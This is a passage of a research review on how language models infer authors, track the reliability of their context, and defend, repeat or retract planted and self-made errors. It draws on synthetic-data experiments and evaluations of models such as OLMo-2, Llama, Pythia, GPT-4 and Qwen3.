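The closest evidence about those documents comes from mathematics. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examines 200,000 randomly chosen documents from the mathematical web text collections OpenWebMath and FineMath. Backtracking, in which a writer abandons an approach that isn't working, and checking one's own results are both infrequent. This fits the premise that writers seldom take things back, but a writer can drop an approach without having said anything false. Mathematics may also be unusual, because published proofs tend to leave out failed attempts.

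Open self-correction is infrequent in text, but *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) finds that OLMo-2 base models, trained on ordinary web data, sometimes explicitly reflect on an error and then correct it. On one task this behaviour is "small but noticeable", and it grows with more pretraining. The paper treats the amount as surprising for models trained on web text and does not settle which kinds of document encourage it. A small group of writers who correct themselves openly, like the live writers in the worked example, would be enough to explain it.

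A base model's rate of self-correction is a risky basis for estimating how often people correct themselves. Some base models go through mid-training, a later stage that uses more selected data and can include worked solutions written by other models. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" through the pretraining and mid-training branches of one base model to find where it enters. If a model learned the word from machine-written reasoning, its use of "wait" would be weak evidence about human authors.

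Several projects have looked for contradictions in Wikipedia, where editors can tag an article that contradicts itself. *WikiContradiction* (2021) tries to detect such articles automatically. *WikiContradict* (2024) uses the tags to help collect 253 contradictions, some within one article and others between articles. That is the size of a benchmark, not a measure of how common contradictions are. Weissman, Ayhan and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Duplicate and Contradictory Information in Wikipedia*, searched for nearly identical sentences and found some that state contradictory facts. This could happen if someone copied a passage about a hurricane into the article on the town it hit, and a later editor updated only one of the copies.

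A contradiction like this shows that a document can have a uniform, authoritative style without having one consistent author. A predictor that inferred a perfectly coherent author from that style would sometimes be wrong. The contradiction is not a retraction, because neither sentence refers to the other.

A limited search found no count of retractions in a pretraining corpus. The search did not cover forum edits, published errata or speech transcripts, where there may be relevant studies.

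### Which texts keep their corrections

A retraction can only teach a model how writers respond to their own errors if the error and the correction appear in the same document, in that order. Common publishing practices often prevent this:

| Kind of text | How people usually correct an error | Are both in the document? |
|---|---|---|
| Book | Change the manuscript or a later edition | No |
| Journal article | Publish a separate erratum | No, they are in two documents |
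| Online news story | Fix the sentence and add a note | Partly, because the note describes an error that is gone |
| Encyclopedia article | Overwrite the sentence | No, except in the edit history |
| Forum post | Fix it silently or add a line starting "Edit:" | Sometimes |
| Chat log | Send another message | Usually |
| Speech transcript | The speaker corrects it aloud | Yes, unless the transcriber tidies it up |

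These are typical practices, not measured rates. A historian may correct fifty dates in a draft, but if a model is trained on the published book, its training data includes only the corrected dates and any mistakes the historian missed.

A historian whose book is finished keeps a wrong date in it mainly because they don't know it is wrong. A model that imitates this author well will therefore keep writing as if 1660 were correct, even if the model recognises the error and the real historian would have been glad to change it.

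Retractions would be difficult to count directly in finished text. At the invented rates in the worked example, writers of finished text would make one retraction in every 50,000 statements, and live writers one in about 42. Researchers could save effort by starting from a known mistake. For example, they could collect every document that dates the Great Fire to 1660 and check how many later give the right year, whether or not they acknowledge the mistake. Repeating this for a few hundred common mistakes would give a retraction rate for each genre, although well-known facts are probably easier to correct than obscure ones.

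### Text by several authors

The same limited search also found no figure to support the premise that most documents have a single author. A useful figure would give the share of tokens, not just documents, that come from texts with several authors, because a model's loss is an average over tokens. A forum thread with 200 replies is one document, but it affects training far more than a short blog post.

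Even in a forum thread, most sentences follow another sentence by the same person. Suppose ten people each write a five-sentence post. The thread has 49 places where one sentence follows another, and the writer stays the same in 40 of them, or 82%. A model trained only on such threads would still usually be right to predict that the current writer will continue. At the other nine places, one person can correct another, so a good predictor should give a correction a much higher probability at the start of a new post than in the middle of one.

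## Small models trained on text built for the test

Nobody can look up what the writer of a web page believed, which makes it hard to check whether a model has inferred the right author. Researchers can avoid this by generating the training text themselves. A program chooses a hidden cause for each document, such as a type of author, and writes the document accordingly. The model is trained only on the documents, and the researchers keep the list of causes so they can check the model's inferences against it.

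Researchers can then compare the list with what the model has learned. They can sample new documents and check whether each could have come from a single cause, or train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the hidden cause from the model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so they also alter the activations and check whether the text changes.

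The design works for any hidden cause. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) applies it to loaded dice, where the cause is the set of probabilities for the six faces and each "document" is a series of rolls. Other papers have used it to study authors, false statements and corrections.

### An encyclopedia with three types of author

Andreas built an artificial encyclopedia that describes a world in simple propositions, such as "cats are mammals" and "elephants are not small". A-type authors believe one set of propositions and B-type authors believe a different set. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article lists propositions that its single author believes.

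Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no label to identify the author, and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. When he sampled new articles from the model, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new articles. When he started the model from the average hidden state of A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time and O-type propositions the rest of the time.

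The 98% may be about the best any observer could do. Suppose that the two sets of beliefs are equally large and don't overlap, and that each token is one proposition (Andreas doesn't specify either). An O-type author would then write five propositions in a row from the same set one time in 16, and nobody could tell such an article from a coherent author's. Since O-type authors write a third of the articles, even a perfect observer would misjudge about 2% of them.

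Under the same assumptions, an ideal predictor would become more committed to one set as propositions from it accumulate. With an empty context, the next proposition is equally likely to come from either set. After one A-type proposition, the chance that the next one comes from set A is 83%, and after five it is 98.5%. If a B-type proposition then appears, the author must be O-type, so the chance drops to 50% and stays there for the rest of the article.

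A predictor that modeled every author as coherent would treat the stray proposition as a slip and go back to set A. Nothing in Andreas's training data would teach a model to do this, because no author in his encyclopedia slips and recovers. His model produced incoherent articles about as often as they occurred in the training data. Their share of the samples is slightly above one third. The small excess could be chance, or the model may occasionally have switched sets in error, since one switch is enough to make an article look O-type.

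This is good evidence that a text predictor can infer an author and that the inference affects what it writes. But the model's articles were coherent because of the authors in its training data. If O-type authors had written the whole encyclopedia, the model would have had no coherent author to infer.

Andreas points out that people write for a purpose rather than listing random facts, and that their beliefs are too complicated for a list of propositions. The authors in his experiment also never infer one proposition from another, so an A-type author is committed only in the sense that it stays within set A. They never retract a proposition either. The experiment therefore supports the claim about inferring authors but can't show how an inferred author would treat a mistake.

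### Pairs of facts that are true or random together

Ravfogel and colleagues built text in which their hypothesis holds by design, so they did not have to rely on their count of non-events in Wikipedia. Each training example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, such as Paris for the capital of France and British for Churchill's nationality. Otherwise both are random, so the example might give Oslo and Peruvian instead.

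"True" here means the attribute that usually follows a subject in the training data. If most documents dated the Great Fire to 1660, that date would count as true. The examples contain no stylistic clues, so a model can tell that an example is unreliable only by comparing the first attribute with what it has memorised.

To see what a model gains by making this comparison, suppose it has memorised every fact and there are n possible attributes, where n is large. Consider its loss on the second attribute:

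1. A model that ignores the first fact gives the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the other 1 − ρ evenly. Its loss is −log ρ on a true example and log n − log(1 − ρ) on a random one.
2. A model that tracks whether the first fact was true has no loss on a true example, because it is certain of the answer. On a random example, its loss is log n, because every attribute is equally likely.
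3. Random examples make up 1 − ρ of the total, so the terms in log n cancel when the average losses are subtracted.

The difference is the entropy of a single true-or-random bit:

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The gain is largest when ρ is 0.5, at 0.69 nats per example. When ρ is 0.99, it is 0.056 nats. Most of that comes from the 1% of examples that are random, where tracking saves about 4.6 nats per example, compared with about 0.01 on the other 99%.

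Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer with a single attention layer on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with ρ at 0.99. It learned in two phases. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first was wrong. A linear probe could distinguish true examples from random ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to lower its confidence in the second attribute when the first was wrong.

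The effect appeared later when random examples were rarer, but it still appeared when only one example in a thousand was random. It did not appear in the fully trained model when every example was true. A predictor can therefore learn to recognise unreliable documents even when they are a very small minority, but only if its training data includes some. This matters for the single-author account because writers who openly correct themselves may also be a small minority.

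### How doubt about one fact spreads to the next

When the model is about to predict the second attribute, its attention layer adds together vectors for the words so far. During training, the vector for each subject becomes roughly the opposite of the vector for its correct attribute. The vectors for France and Paris therefore nearly cancel out, while those for France and Oslo leave a large remainder.

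The model then normalises the combined vector, rescaling it to a fixed length. If the first fact was correct, little of it remains in the vector, so rescaling amplifies the part that points to Churchill's nationality and the model makes a confident prediction. If the first fact was wrong, what remains of it takes up much of the fixed length, and the prediction becomes less certain.

Before normalisation, a linear probe on this model did no better than always guessing the more common class. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false in a simplified version of the model. They present this as one of several possible mechanisms.

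They repeated the training with short factual sentences from a dataset called CounterFact, using transformers closer in design to ordinary language models. They made a false version of each fact by swapping in an attribute from another fact of the same kind. The models again memorised the facts first and later became less confident after a false statement. But each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show that a mistake about a date would make a model less confident about a street.

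### False sentences in front of Llama and Pythia

Ravfogel and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained on ordinary text. They showed it statements about which language a person speaks, either all true or all false, and then asked it to complete another statement of the same kind. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. For example, a probability of 80% after the true statements would correspond to about 18% after the false ones.

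A linear probe could distinguish true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. To test whether this information affected the answers, the researchers calculated the model's average activations for true statements and for false ones, then added a multiple of the difference to its activations in one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements, partly reversing their effect. But that increase alone doesn't show that the model had stopped treating its context as unreliable. The change might only have made it more confident in familiar facts, in which case it would have a similar effect after true statements.

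The drop in probability is a clear case of reliability inference. The false statements are about other people, so a wrong answer about a new person would not defend those statements. The program that generates the training data also draws the two wrong attributes independently. Once a model has detected that an example is random, the particular error in the first fact provides no information about the second, so a model trained on such examples has no opportunity to learn to commit to a particular mistake.

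A test of commitment would need a second statement that depends on the first. Researchers could give a model the false claim that a French actor's native language is Dutch, then ask which newspaper he grew up reading. A model that had inferred only that the source is unreliable would assign more probability to many wrong answers, whereas a model committed to the claim would favour a Dutch newspaper.

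Another possible explanation of the Llama result doesn't involve an author. Two false statements in a row set a pattern of a name followed by an arbitrary language, and the model may just be continuing that pattern. The results can't distinguish this from an inference that the writer is careless, because both explanations predict a less confident answer.

The researchers also looked for the effect in Pythia-6.9B, an open base model trained on web text. They took saved copies from different stages of its training and had each one complete a statement that followed either all true or all false statements.

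| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false statements | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Uncertainty here is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. The probe predicts whether the earlier statements were true, and guessing would score 0.5.

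In Pythia, memory for facts and sensitivity to false context grew together rather than in two separate phases, although the sensitivity kept growing after memorisation had slowed. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation produced the effect in Pythia, so their small model may explain why a text predictor would track truth but not how large models do it. The Pythia result also shows that a model can infer reliability without post-training, since Pythia had none.

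### Errors followed at once by corrections

Unlike the encyclopedia and the paired facts, the training text in *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) contains many corrections. It uses program-generated school mathematics problems about things like the number of backpacks in a film studio. Each problem defines some quantities in terms of others, and the solution works out one quantity per sentence. The arithmetic is easy because it uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 22, so the main difficulty is calculating the quantities in a workable order. A typical mistake is to start on a quantity before finding the others it depends on.

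The researchers put this kind of mistake into the training solutions. Before each correct sentence, the program had a fixed probability of inserting a false start, which was the name of a quantity the solver wasn't ready to calculate, followed by a special marker meaning "go back". After each false start, it could insert another with the same probability. This gives an average of one false start for every four correct steps at a probability of 0.2, and one for every correct step at 0.5.

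All the models in the comparison saw the same number of tokens, so those trained on more errors saw fewer problems. The tests included problems longer than any in training. One group of models trained on problems of up to 15 steps and another on problems of up to 21. Their accuracy on the longest test problems was:

| Probability of inserting an error | 23-step problems | 32-step problems |
|---|---|---|
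| 0 | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 87.2% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.4 | 90.6% | 94.8% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 93.9% |

These models learned to predict both the errors and the corrections. Ye and colleagues also tried masking, which removes the inserted errors from the loss so that training doesn't reward the model for producing them. At an error probability of 0.5, masking raised accuracy slightly, to 94.8% on the 23-step problems and 96.2% on the 32-step ones. Most of the improvement occurred without masking.

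### Whether the models learned to make mistakes

Models trained on text with an error probability of 0.2 still rarely went back to correct an error, doing so fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. With a probability of 0.5, they went back two to four times, and masking reduced this number.

The rates are low partly because a low temperature favours the most probable continuation when the program picks tokens, and that is still a correct sentence. A solution that followed the training text exactly would contain nearly six false starts over 23 steps at a probability of 0.2. Ye and colleagues explain that a correct sentence can be the most probable continuation even at a probability of 0.5. If a step has two correct continuations and eight possible errors, each correct one has a probability of 25% and each error only about 6%.

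The models' output was therefore more careful than the text they had learned from. Greedy decoding could hide retractions in the same way. If a base model gives a retraction a probability of 30% after an error, greedy decoding may never produce one, even though the model has learned that such authors often correct themselves. To compare a model's retraction rate with that of human writers, researchers should sample at a temperature of 1 or read the probabilities directly.

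### Detecting a mistake without correcting it

Ye and colleagues also discuss models trained only on correct solutions. After such a model names the next quantity, a probe can predict from the model's activations whether that quantity is ready to be calculated. The probe is right 99% of the time over all quantities. When the model has just made a mistake, the probe classifies the quantity as not ready in about 60% of cases.

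The 60% rate is notable because these are cases in which the model has just chosen the wrong quantity. Ye and colleagues suggest that the mistake becomes easier to detect once the quantity's name is in the context, because the model then attends to what that quantity depends on. The model continues anyway because its training data had no solutions that go back, so it gives going back almost no probability.

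The researchers tried using the probe to correct these models. Whenever the probe detected a mistake, their program deleted the sentence and sampled another, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy on the 23-step problems from 78% to only about 80%, far less than training on corrections did. A perfect detector would have helped much more, because even a small rate of false alarms and missed errors adds up over a long solution.

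LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights, also failed to teach models trained on error-free solutions to correct mistakes. Training all the weights on enough examples worked, but it took as much compute as training on corrections from the start. A model can therefore contain signs of a mistake long before it can correct one.

These results fit the account's explanation of why models rarely retract errors. Generating text one token at a time doesn't prevent a model from retracting an error, because the same kind of network does so after training on text that contains retractions. Ye and colleagues conjecture, without offering a count, that ordinary models rarely retract errors because people who notice an error in an article delete it.

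But their false starts are a very mild kind of error. The solver names a quantity and goes back before giving it a value, so the text contains no false statement and no later step depends on the false start. It is like a historian writing "The Great Fire broke out in" and then deciding to describe the weather first. The error would be more serious if the historian dated the fire to 1660, wrote two paragraphs about Charles II based on that date, and then withdrew it.

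In another version, the program inserted a quantity from a later sentence of the correct solution as a false start, without checking whether the solver could already have calculated it, so a false start wasn't necessarily an error. At an error probability of 0.2, the model solved 91.0% of the 23-step problems, almost the same as with genuine errors. At 0.5, its accuracy fell to 61.1%. Ye and colleagues think this kind of text encourages a model not to skip steps. This may also explain some of the benefit of their original corrections, in which case accuracy is an imperfect measure of how well a model has learned to retract.

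*RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a model with 1.5 billion parameters that turns questions into database queries. Accuracy was 58.7% after further training with an error probability of 0.2, compared with 54.7% after further training on error-free text. The trained model was less confident in the tokens before a "go back" marker than in those after it, which suggests that it had learned when to use the marker and wasn't inserting it at random.

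An inserted error can still differ from the errors a model makes by itself. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that models fine-tuned on inserted errors and corrections mostly failed to correct their own mistakes.

### What the built text leaves out

Real errors are seldom random. Someone who gets the year of the Great Fire wrong is more likely to write 1660 or 1665 than 1203, and many people may share the same wrong date. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real false statements have their own distribution, but their program treats all wrong attributes alike. Plausible errors are harder to detect and give a writer more to build on.

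The artificial authors also have no style, which helps researchers test whether a model can judge reliability from facts alone. In real text, an academic tone, a forum username or frequent spelling mistakes may suggest what kind of author wrote it before any checkable claim appears. A model could use these clues without comparing the claims with what it has memorised.

These authors are also more consistent than most people. An A-type author never writes a proposition from outside set A, and an error in the mathematics text always leads to a correction. Most people get some things right and others wrong, and correct only some of their mistakes. The training text also contains no hedges, quotations or interviews, so these experiments can't test the predictions about expressions of doubt or changes of speaker.

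The most useful missing experiment would train a model on a mix of documents from authors with different habits of correction. Researchers could generate these documents from the two types of author in the worked example. The false statements should have consequences later in the document, and some corrections should come several sentences after the error. If one retraction didn't make the model more likely to retract the next error, the model would have learned how often corrections occur but not which type of author makes them.

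## Planted errors: does the model defend, repeat or correct them?

After a passage that wrongly dates the Great Fire to 1660, a model might defend the date, make a mistake about something else, or give the right year, with or without admitting the error. Defending the date suggests commitment, and an unrelated mistake suggests reliability inference. A correction counts against the single-author account only if people who write that kind of text rarely correct themselves.

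As with Chakrabarti's ratio, a model's own mistakes may cluster just because the topic is hard. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting an error and giving the model the same text with and without it. Some experiments use models' own errors instead, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### Defending an error

For their 2023 experiment on snowballing errors, Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions and put them to two assistants, ChatGPT (in its GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4:

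- **Primes.** Is this number prime? Every number was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes.
- **Senators.** Did a US senator ever represent this state and attend this college? The right answer was always no.
- **Flights.** Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one particular city to another? The right answer was always no.

A wrong answer to any of these questions needs a specific false claim to support it, such as an incorrect factorisation, a false detail about a senator's education or a flight that isn't on the list. The questions are too hard to answer reliably in one step, but GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time and ChatGPT about 98% of the time, so they usually answered before doing any working. Whenever either model was wrong, it then justified its answer.

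One question asked whether New Hampshire had ever had a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale, who really was a senator for the state. It added that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College in 1827 and later attended the University of Pennsylvania's law school. In a new session, the researchers asked whether the University of Pennsylvania was Hale's alma mater. GPT-4 answered that it wasn't, and that he had gone to Bowdoin. The law school is a revealing detail, because it makes room for the opening "Yes" without changing where Hale took his degree. (It also makes the check imperfect, since the second question didn't mention the law school.)

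The researchers checked the false claims in this way for every wrong answer:

| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong answers | Recognised separately | GPT-4: wrong answers | Recognised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 339 | 125 (37%) | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| Senators | 153 | 98 (64%) | 435 | 323 (74%) |
| Flights | 410 | 396 (97%) | 442 | 417 (94%) |

The published averages are 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. The ChatGPT average relies on a figure of 68.6% for the senators, which doesn't match 98 out of 153. ChatGPT's results also differed widely between the sets. It rejected only 37% of its false factorisations when asked about them separately, so it may have been unable to identify most of them as false.

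The results for primes have another weakness. The right answer to the separate question, such as whether 13 divides 9,791, was always no. A model that tends to answer "No" to questions about numbers would wrongly deny that 9,791 is prime and then rightly deny that 13 divides it. That tendency can't explain the results for flights, where both models wrongly answered "Yes" to the main question and then usually answered "No" about the flight they had invented. The flight results are therefore the best evidence of the three.

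These errors look like commitment because they are the particular false claims that the opening answer required. But the models may have been imitating a competent author rather than one who defends mistakes. In ordinary text, someone who writes that a number isn't prime has usually found a factor and gives it in the next sentence. GPT-4 produced the "No" without finding one, then continued as though the writer had. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described with the two boxes. The false factorisation would look the same whether the model had inferred a stubborn author or a competent one who had done the calculation.

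When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, average error rates fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. This fits the idea that answering too early caused many of the errors, though reasoning step by step also gave the models more opportunity to calculate. GPT-4 still made 58 errors, and it recognised the false claims in 55 of them when asked separately. Sampling at a higher temperature made little difference. In a few cases, GPT-4 admitted a mistake and revised its answer.

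These assistants are now several years old, and many newer models reason before they answer, so the same rates may not apply to them.

### Making further errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that gave them almost nothing to justify. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the total was 40 and the next word was worth −15, for example, the right answer was 25. The prompt supplied the plan and all the facts the model needed.

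All but the two smallest models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in over half of its runs by turn 15. If accuracy were a constant 99% per turn, half of the runs would still be free of mistakes after about 69 turns. If only half are free of mistakes by turn 15, the average accuracy is only about 95% per turn.

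Earlier mistakes can't have caused this decline, because the measure includes only runs with no mistakes so far. To test the effect of mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with a history they had written, controlling the share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the whole history was correct, which shows that length alone causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as more errors were added to the history, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

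The larger models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, with more than 200 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Chakrabarti found a similar pattern in factual answers. A better predictor might be better at inferring that a writer is careless, or it might just be better at continuing any pattern in its context.

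Commitment to earlier errors can't explain the decline, because an answer counts as right if the model adds the correct number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the history gives 50 where the total should be 40, and the next word is worth −15. An answer of 35 is marked right, while 25, the true total, is marked wrong. The decline must therefore have come from new mistakes or from silent corrections of old ones. Silent corrections are unlikely here, since a model that answers without written working would have to sum as many as a hundred numbers in a single step.

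The effect disappeared when Sinha and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3 models in thinking mode. These models had been trained with reinforcement learning to write out their working before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to succeed at the task instead of producing the most likely continuation, and the chat format deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn more independently.

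They also report that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their thinking. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule. A model that ignored those answers would have to add up all the numbers again, and its correct total would then count as wrong whenever the previous total was wrong. Perhaps the models used the previous total without mentioning it.

Models still became less accurate as errors increased when they wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt told them to. Telling models to check their previous answer gave mixed results, partly because the checks introduced new mistakes and used up the context. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, which confirms that something in the older turns was harmful.

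The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings by reading annotated records of AI agents that had failed at their tasks. They estimate that something like it appears in about 48% of failures in a simulated household (ALFWorld), 33% in online shopping (WebShop) and 20% on a set of general assistant tasks (GAIA). But they searched for agents that kept repeating a mistake, which is closer to commitment or copying than to the new arithmetic errors in the main experiment. Nobody reran these tasks without the first mistake, so the estimates can't show what caused the later mistakes.

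### Correcting an error

Most of the evidence about corrections by base models comes from *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, by Essential AI. The researchers tested 40 checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. All the checkpoints predate mid-training, so machine-written reasoning is less of a concern than in the finished models.

Each test gave the model a question, followed by reasoning that led to a wrong answer. In the mathematics tests, the language model DeepSeek-V3 turned a correct solution into a program, changed one part of it and turned the result back into prose. The change might be to multiply the starting quantity by a random number, alter a calculation, insert an unnecessary step or leave one out. The researchers discarded any altered solution that still reached the right answer. They usually ended the flawed reasoning with "Wait,".

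*Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (Chang, Lee and Wu, 2025) gives an example from the same kind of data. John drives for 3 hours at 60 mph, so he is 180 miles from home when he turns back. He then spends 2 hours in standing traffic, half an hour at 30 mph and an hour and a half at 80 mph. The altered solution has the correct distance for the return drive, 15 + 120 = 135 miles, but then gives his distance from home as 180 miles instead of 45. A model that accepts this last step will answer 180.

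The OLMo-2 checkpoints corrected at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset. This is a very weak test, because a single correction among the 8,223 altered solutions in one dataset would have been enough to pass. The trend over training is more informative. Accuracy on that dataset correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining compute.

The researchers count a right answer as an explicit correction if the model acknowledges the mistake, and as an implicit correction if it doesn't. Only explicit corrections are retractions. In an implicit one, the model may have ignored the planted error and solved the question again from the beginning, since the question is still in the context. Explicit corrections became more common with pretraining on the same dataset (a correlation of 0.85), while the rate of implicit corrections was almost uncorrelated with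 it (−0.01).

They used DeepSeek-V3 to identify explicit acknowledgements and compared its judgements with human labels on three datasets. At least 95% of the acknowledgements it found were real, but it missed 24% to 39% of all real ones, so the true acknowledgement rates are probably higher than reported.

The models were worse at correcting their own errors. They made at least one correction in 154 of the 240 combinations, although these questions were hard by design, because every checkpoint of the same size had already failed them. Acknowledgements of error again became more common with pretraining (a correlation of 0.75 on the dataset above), but accuracy in correcting them improved much less (0.32).

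### What the cue contributes

To isolate the effect of "Wait,", the researchers also ended the flawed reasoning with nothing, or with "Wait, I made a mistake". With no cue at all, later checkpoints still solved more problems than earlier ones, but they did so implicitly. The full admission raised accuracy greatly. "Wait," gave results in between, which the researchers summarise with a formula:

accuracy after "Wait," = e × a + (1 − e) × s

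Here e is how often the model acknowledges a mistake after "Wait,", a is its accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and s is how often it corrects a mistake implicitly with no cue. For example, if e is 40%, a is 50% and s is 10%, the model will be right 26% of the time.

This formula has the same form as the sum over types of author. After "Wait,", the writer may or may not be about to admit a mistake. If the model writes the admission itself, it is then about as accurate as when the prompt contains one. If it doesn't, it is about as accurate as with no cue. The formula is consistent with a model that averages over two kinds of writer, but it only describes the results and doesn't show that the model represents any writer.

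Chang and colleagues give exact rates for altered mathematics problems from this dataset. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B, with various words and symbols after the flawed reasoning:

| What follows the flawed reasoning | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Alternatively" | 47.0% | 68.4% |
| "Wait" | 36.0% | 58.7% |
| "Check" | 36.3% | 53.7% |
| A neutral symbol (average of three) | 29.5% | 33.5% |
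| "Answer" | 3.7% | 15.7% |

For Qwen2.5-3B, "Wait" was only 6.5 percentage points better than a neutral symbol, while the neutral symbols were about 26 points better than "Answer". Whether the model had to conclude at once mattered more than whether the text hinted at a mistake. In the problem about John, the model replied 180 miles after "Answer", recalculated and got 120 after a neutral symbol, and got the right answer, 45, after "Wait".

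Two other words that don't usually announce a correction did at least as well as "Wait" in the same model. "Then" produced a rate of 46.2% in Qwen2.5-3B, and "Furthermore" produced 58.8% in Gemma3-4B. Much of the benefit of "Wait" may therefore come from keeping the reasoning going, but not all of it can, since "Oops" did better than any of these words in Gemma3-4B, at 70.3%.

The scoring probably exaggerates these differences. A reply counted as right if the correct number appeared anywhere in it, so longer replies had more chances to include it, and "Answer" tends to produce short ones.

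### Whether corrections refute the account

A base model that corrects planted errors may still have learned to predict committed authors. The account allows for corrections in text whose writers openly change their minds, and the cue "Wait," strongly suggests such a writer. After this cue, one OLMo-2 checkpoint wrote "we forgot the cow!" and another wrote "what? I thought it was Louisiana?" These continuations sound more like the live writers of the worked example than like a published solution.

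The implicit corrections need another explanation, because they occurred without a cue. A real author may make a slip, such as mistyping a number while copying from correct notes, and still give the right final answer. The author never believed the wrong step and so has nothing to retract. Some of the planted errors look like slips. If the question mentions 8 apples and the solution begins with 8 × 2 = 16 apples, it is hard to imagine that the writer believes there are 16.

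This makes the planted errors very different from a wrong date for the Great Fire. The mathematics question stays in the context and contradicts the error, but a historian who thinks the fire broke out in 1660 may write a whole book without coming across anything that contradicts that date.

A less prominent experiment in the same paper tests commitment more directly. The researchers showed the checkpoints a question and some flawed reasoning, then compared the perplexity of two endings, the wrong answer that followed from the reasoning and the right answer that contradicted it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means the text was more predictable to the model. There was no cue, and the model didn't have to generate anything.

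The models consistently gave the wrong ending a lower perplexity. The researchers describe this as a possible "local consistency bias", which the single-author account predicts for a base model. But the difference shrank as pretraining continued, and at some checkpoints of the largest model it was close to zero. The account does not easily explain this, because if writers seldom depart from their own reasoning, more training should not raise the probability a model assigns to such departures.

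Part of the change could come from the measure. The researchers calculated perplexity over the reasoning and the answer together, so a long passage dilutes the effect of a short answer. Suppose the answer is one of 100 tokens, and the right answer is ten times less probable than the wrong one. Perplexity is then only about 2.3% higher with the right answer, a difference of about 0.09 if the perplexity is 4 but 0.05 if it is 2. Perplexity normally falls during pretraining, so the difference would shrink even if the wrong answer stayed ten times more probable. Reporting the probability of the answer alone would avoid this problem.

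These results neither refute the account nor strongly support it. A fairer test would compare genres by placing the same flawed solution in a printed textbook and in a homework forum, with no cue in either.

### Reasoning models that keep their first answer

In October 2026, Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, reported that reasoning often fails to change a wrong first answer. They asked a model for an immediate answer, then had it solve the same question with full reasoning. They used Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B, an assistant without a separate thinking mode, and counted how often a wrong first answer came back unchanged:

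| Question set | Qwen3-8B: first answer wrong | Same wrong answer after reasoning | Qwen3-Next-80B: first answer wrong | Same wrong answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (specialist knowledge) | 52% | 26% | 41% | 32% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 42% | 62% | 38% | 59% |
| DetectBench (implicit evidence) | 44% | 36% | 39% | 35% |

The second figure for each model is the share of its wrong first answers that it kept. On MuSR, for example, Qwen3-8B got 42% of the questions wrong at first and kept 62% of those wrong answers, or about 26% of all questions. The larger model was more accurate at first on every set, but it wasn't consistently better at abandoning a wrong answer.

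This persistence may not show commitment to the first answer. Shen and Yao didn't plant the errors, and they don't make clear whether the first answer remained in the context during the reasoning. If it didn't, the model had no earlier statement to be consistent with. It could have reached the same wrong answer twice because the question was misleading.

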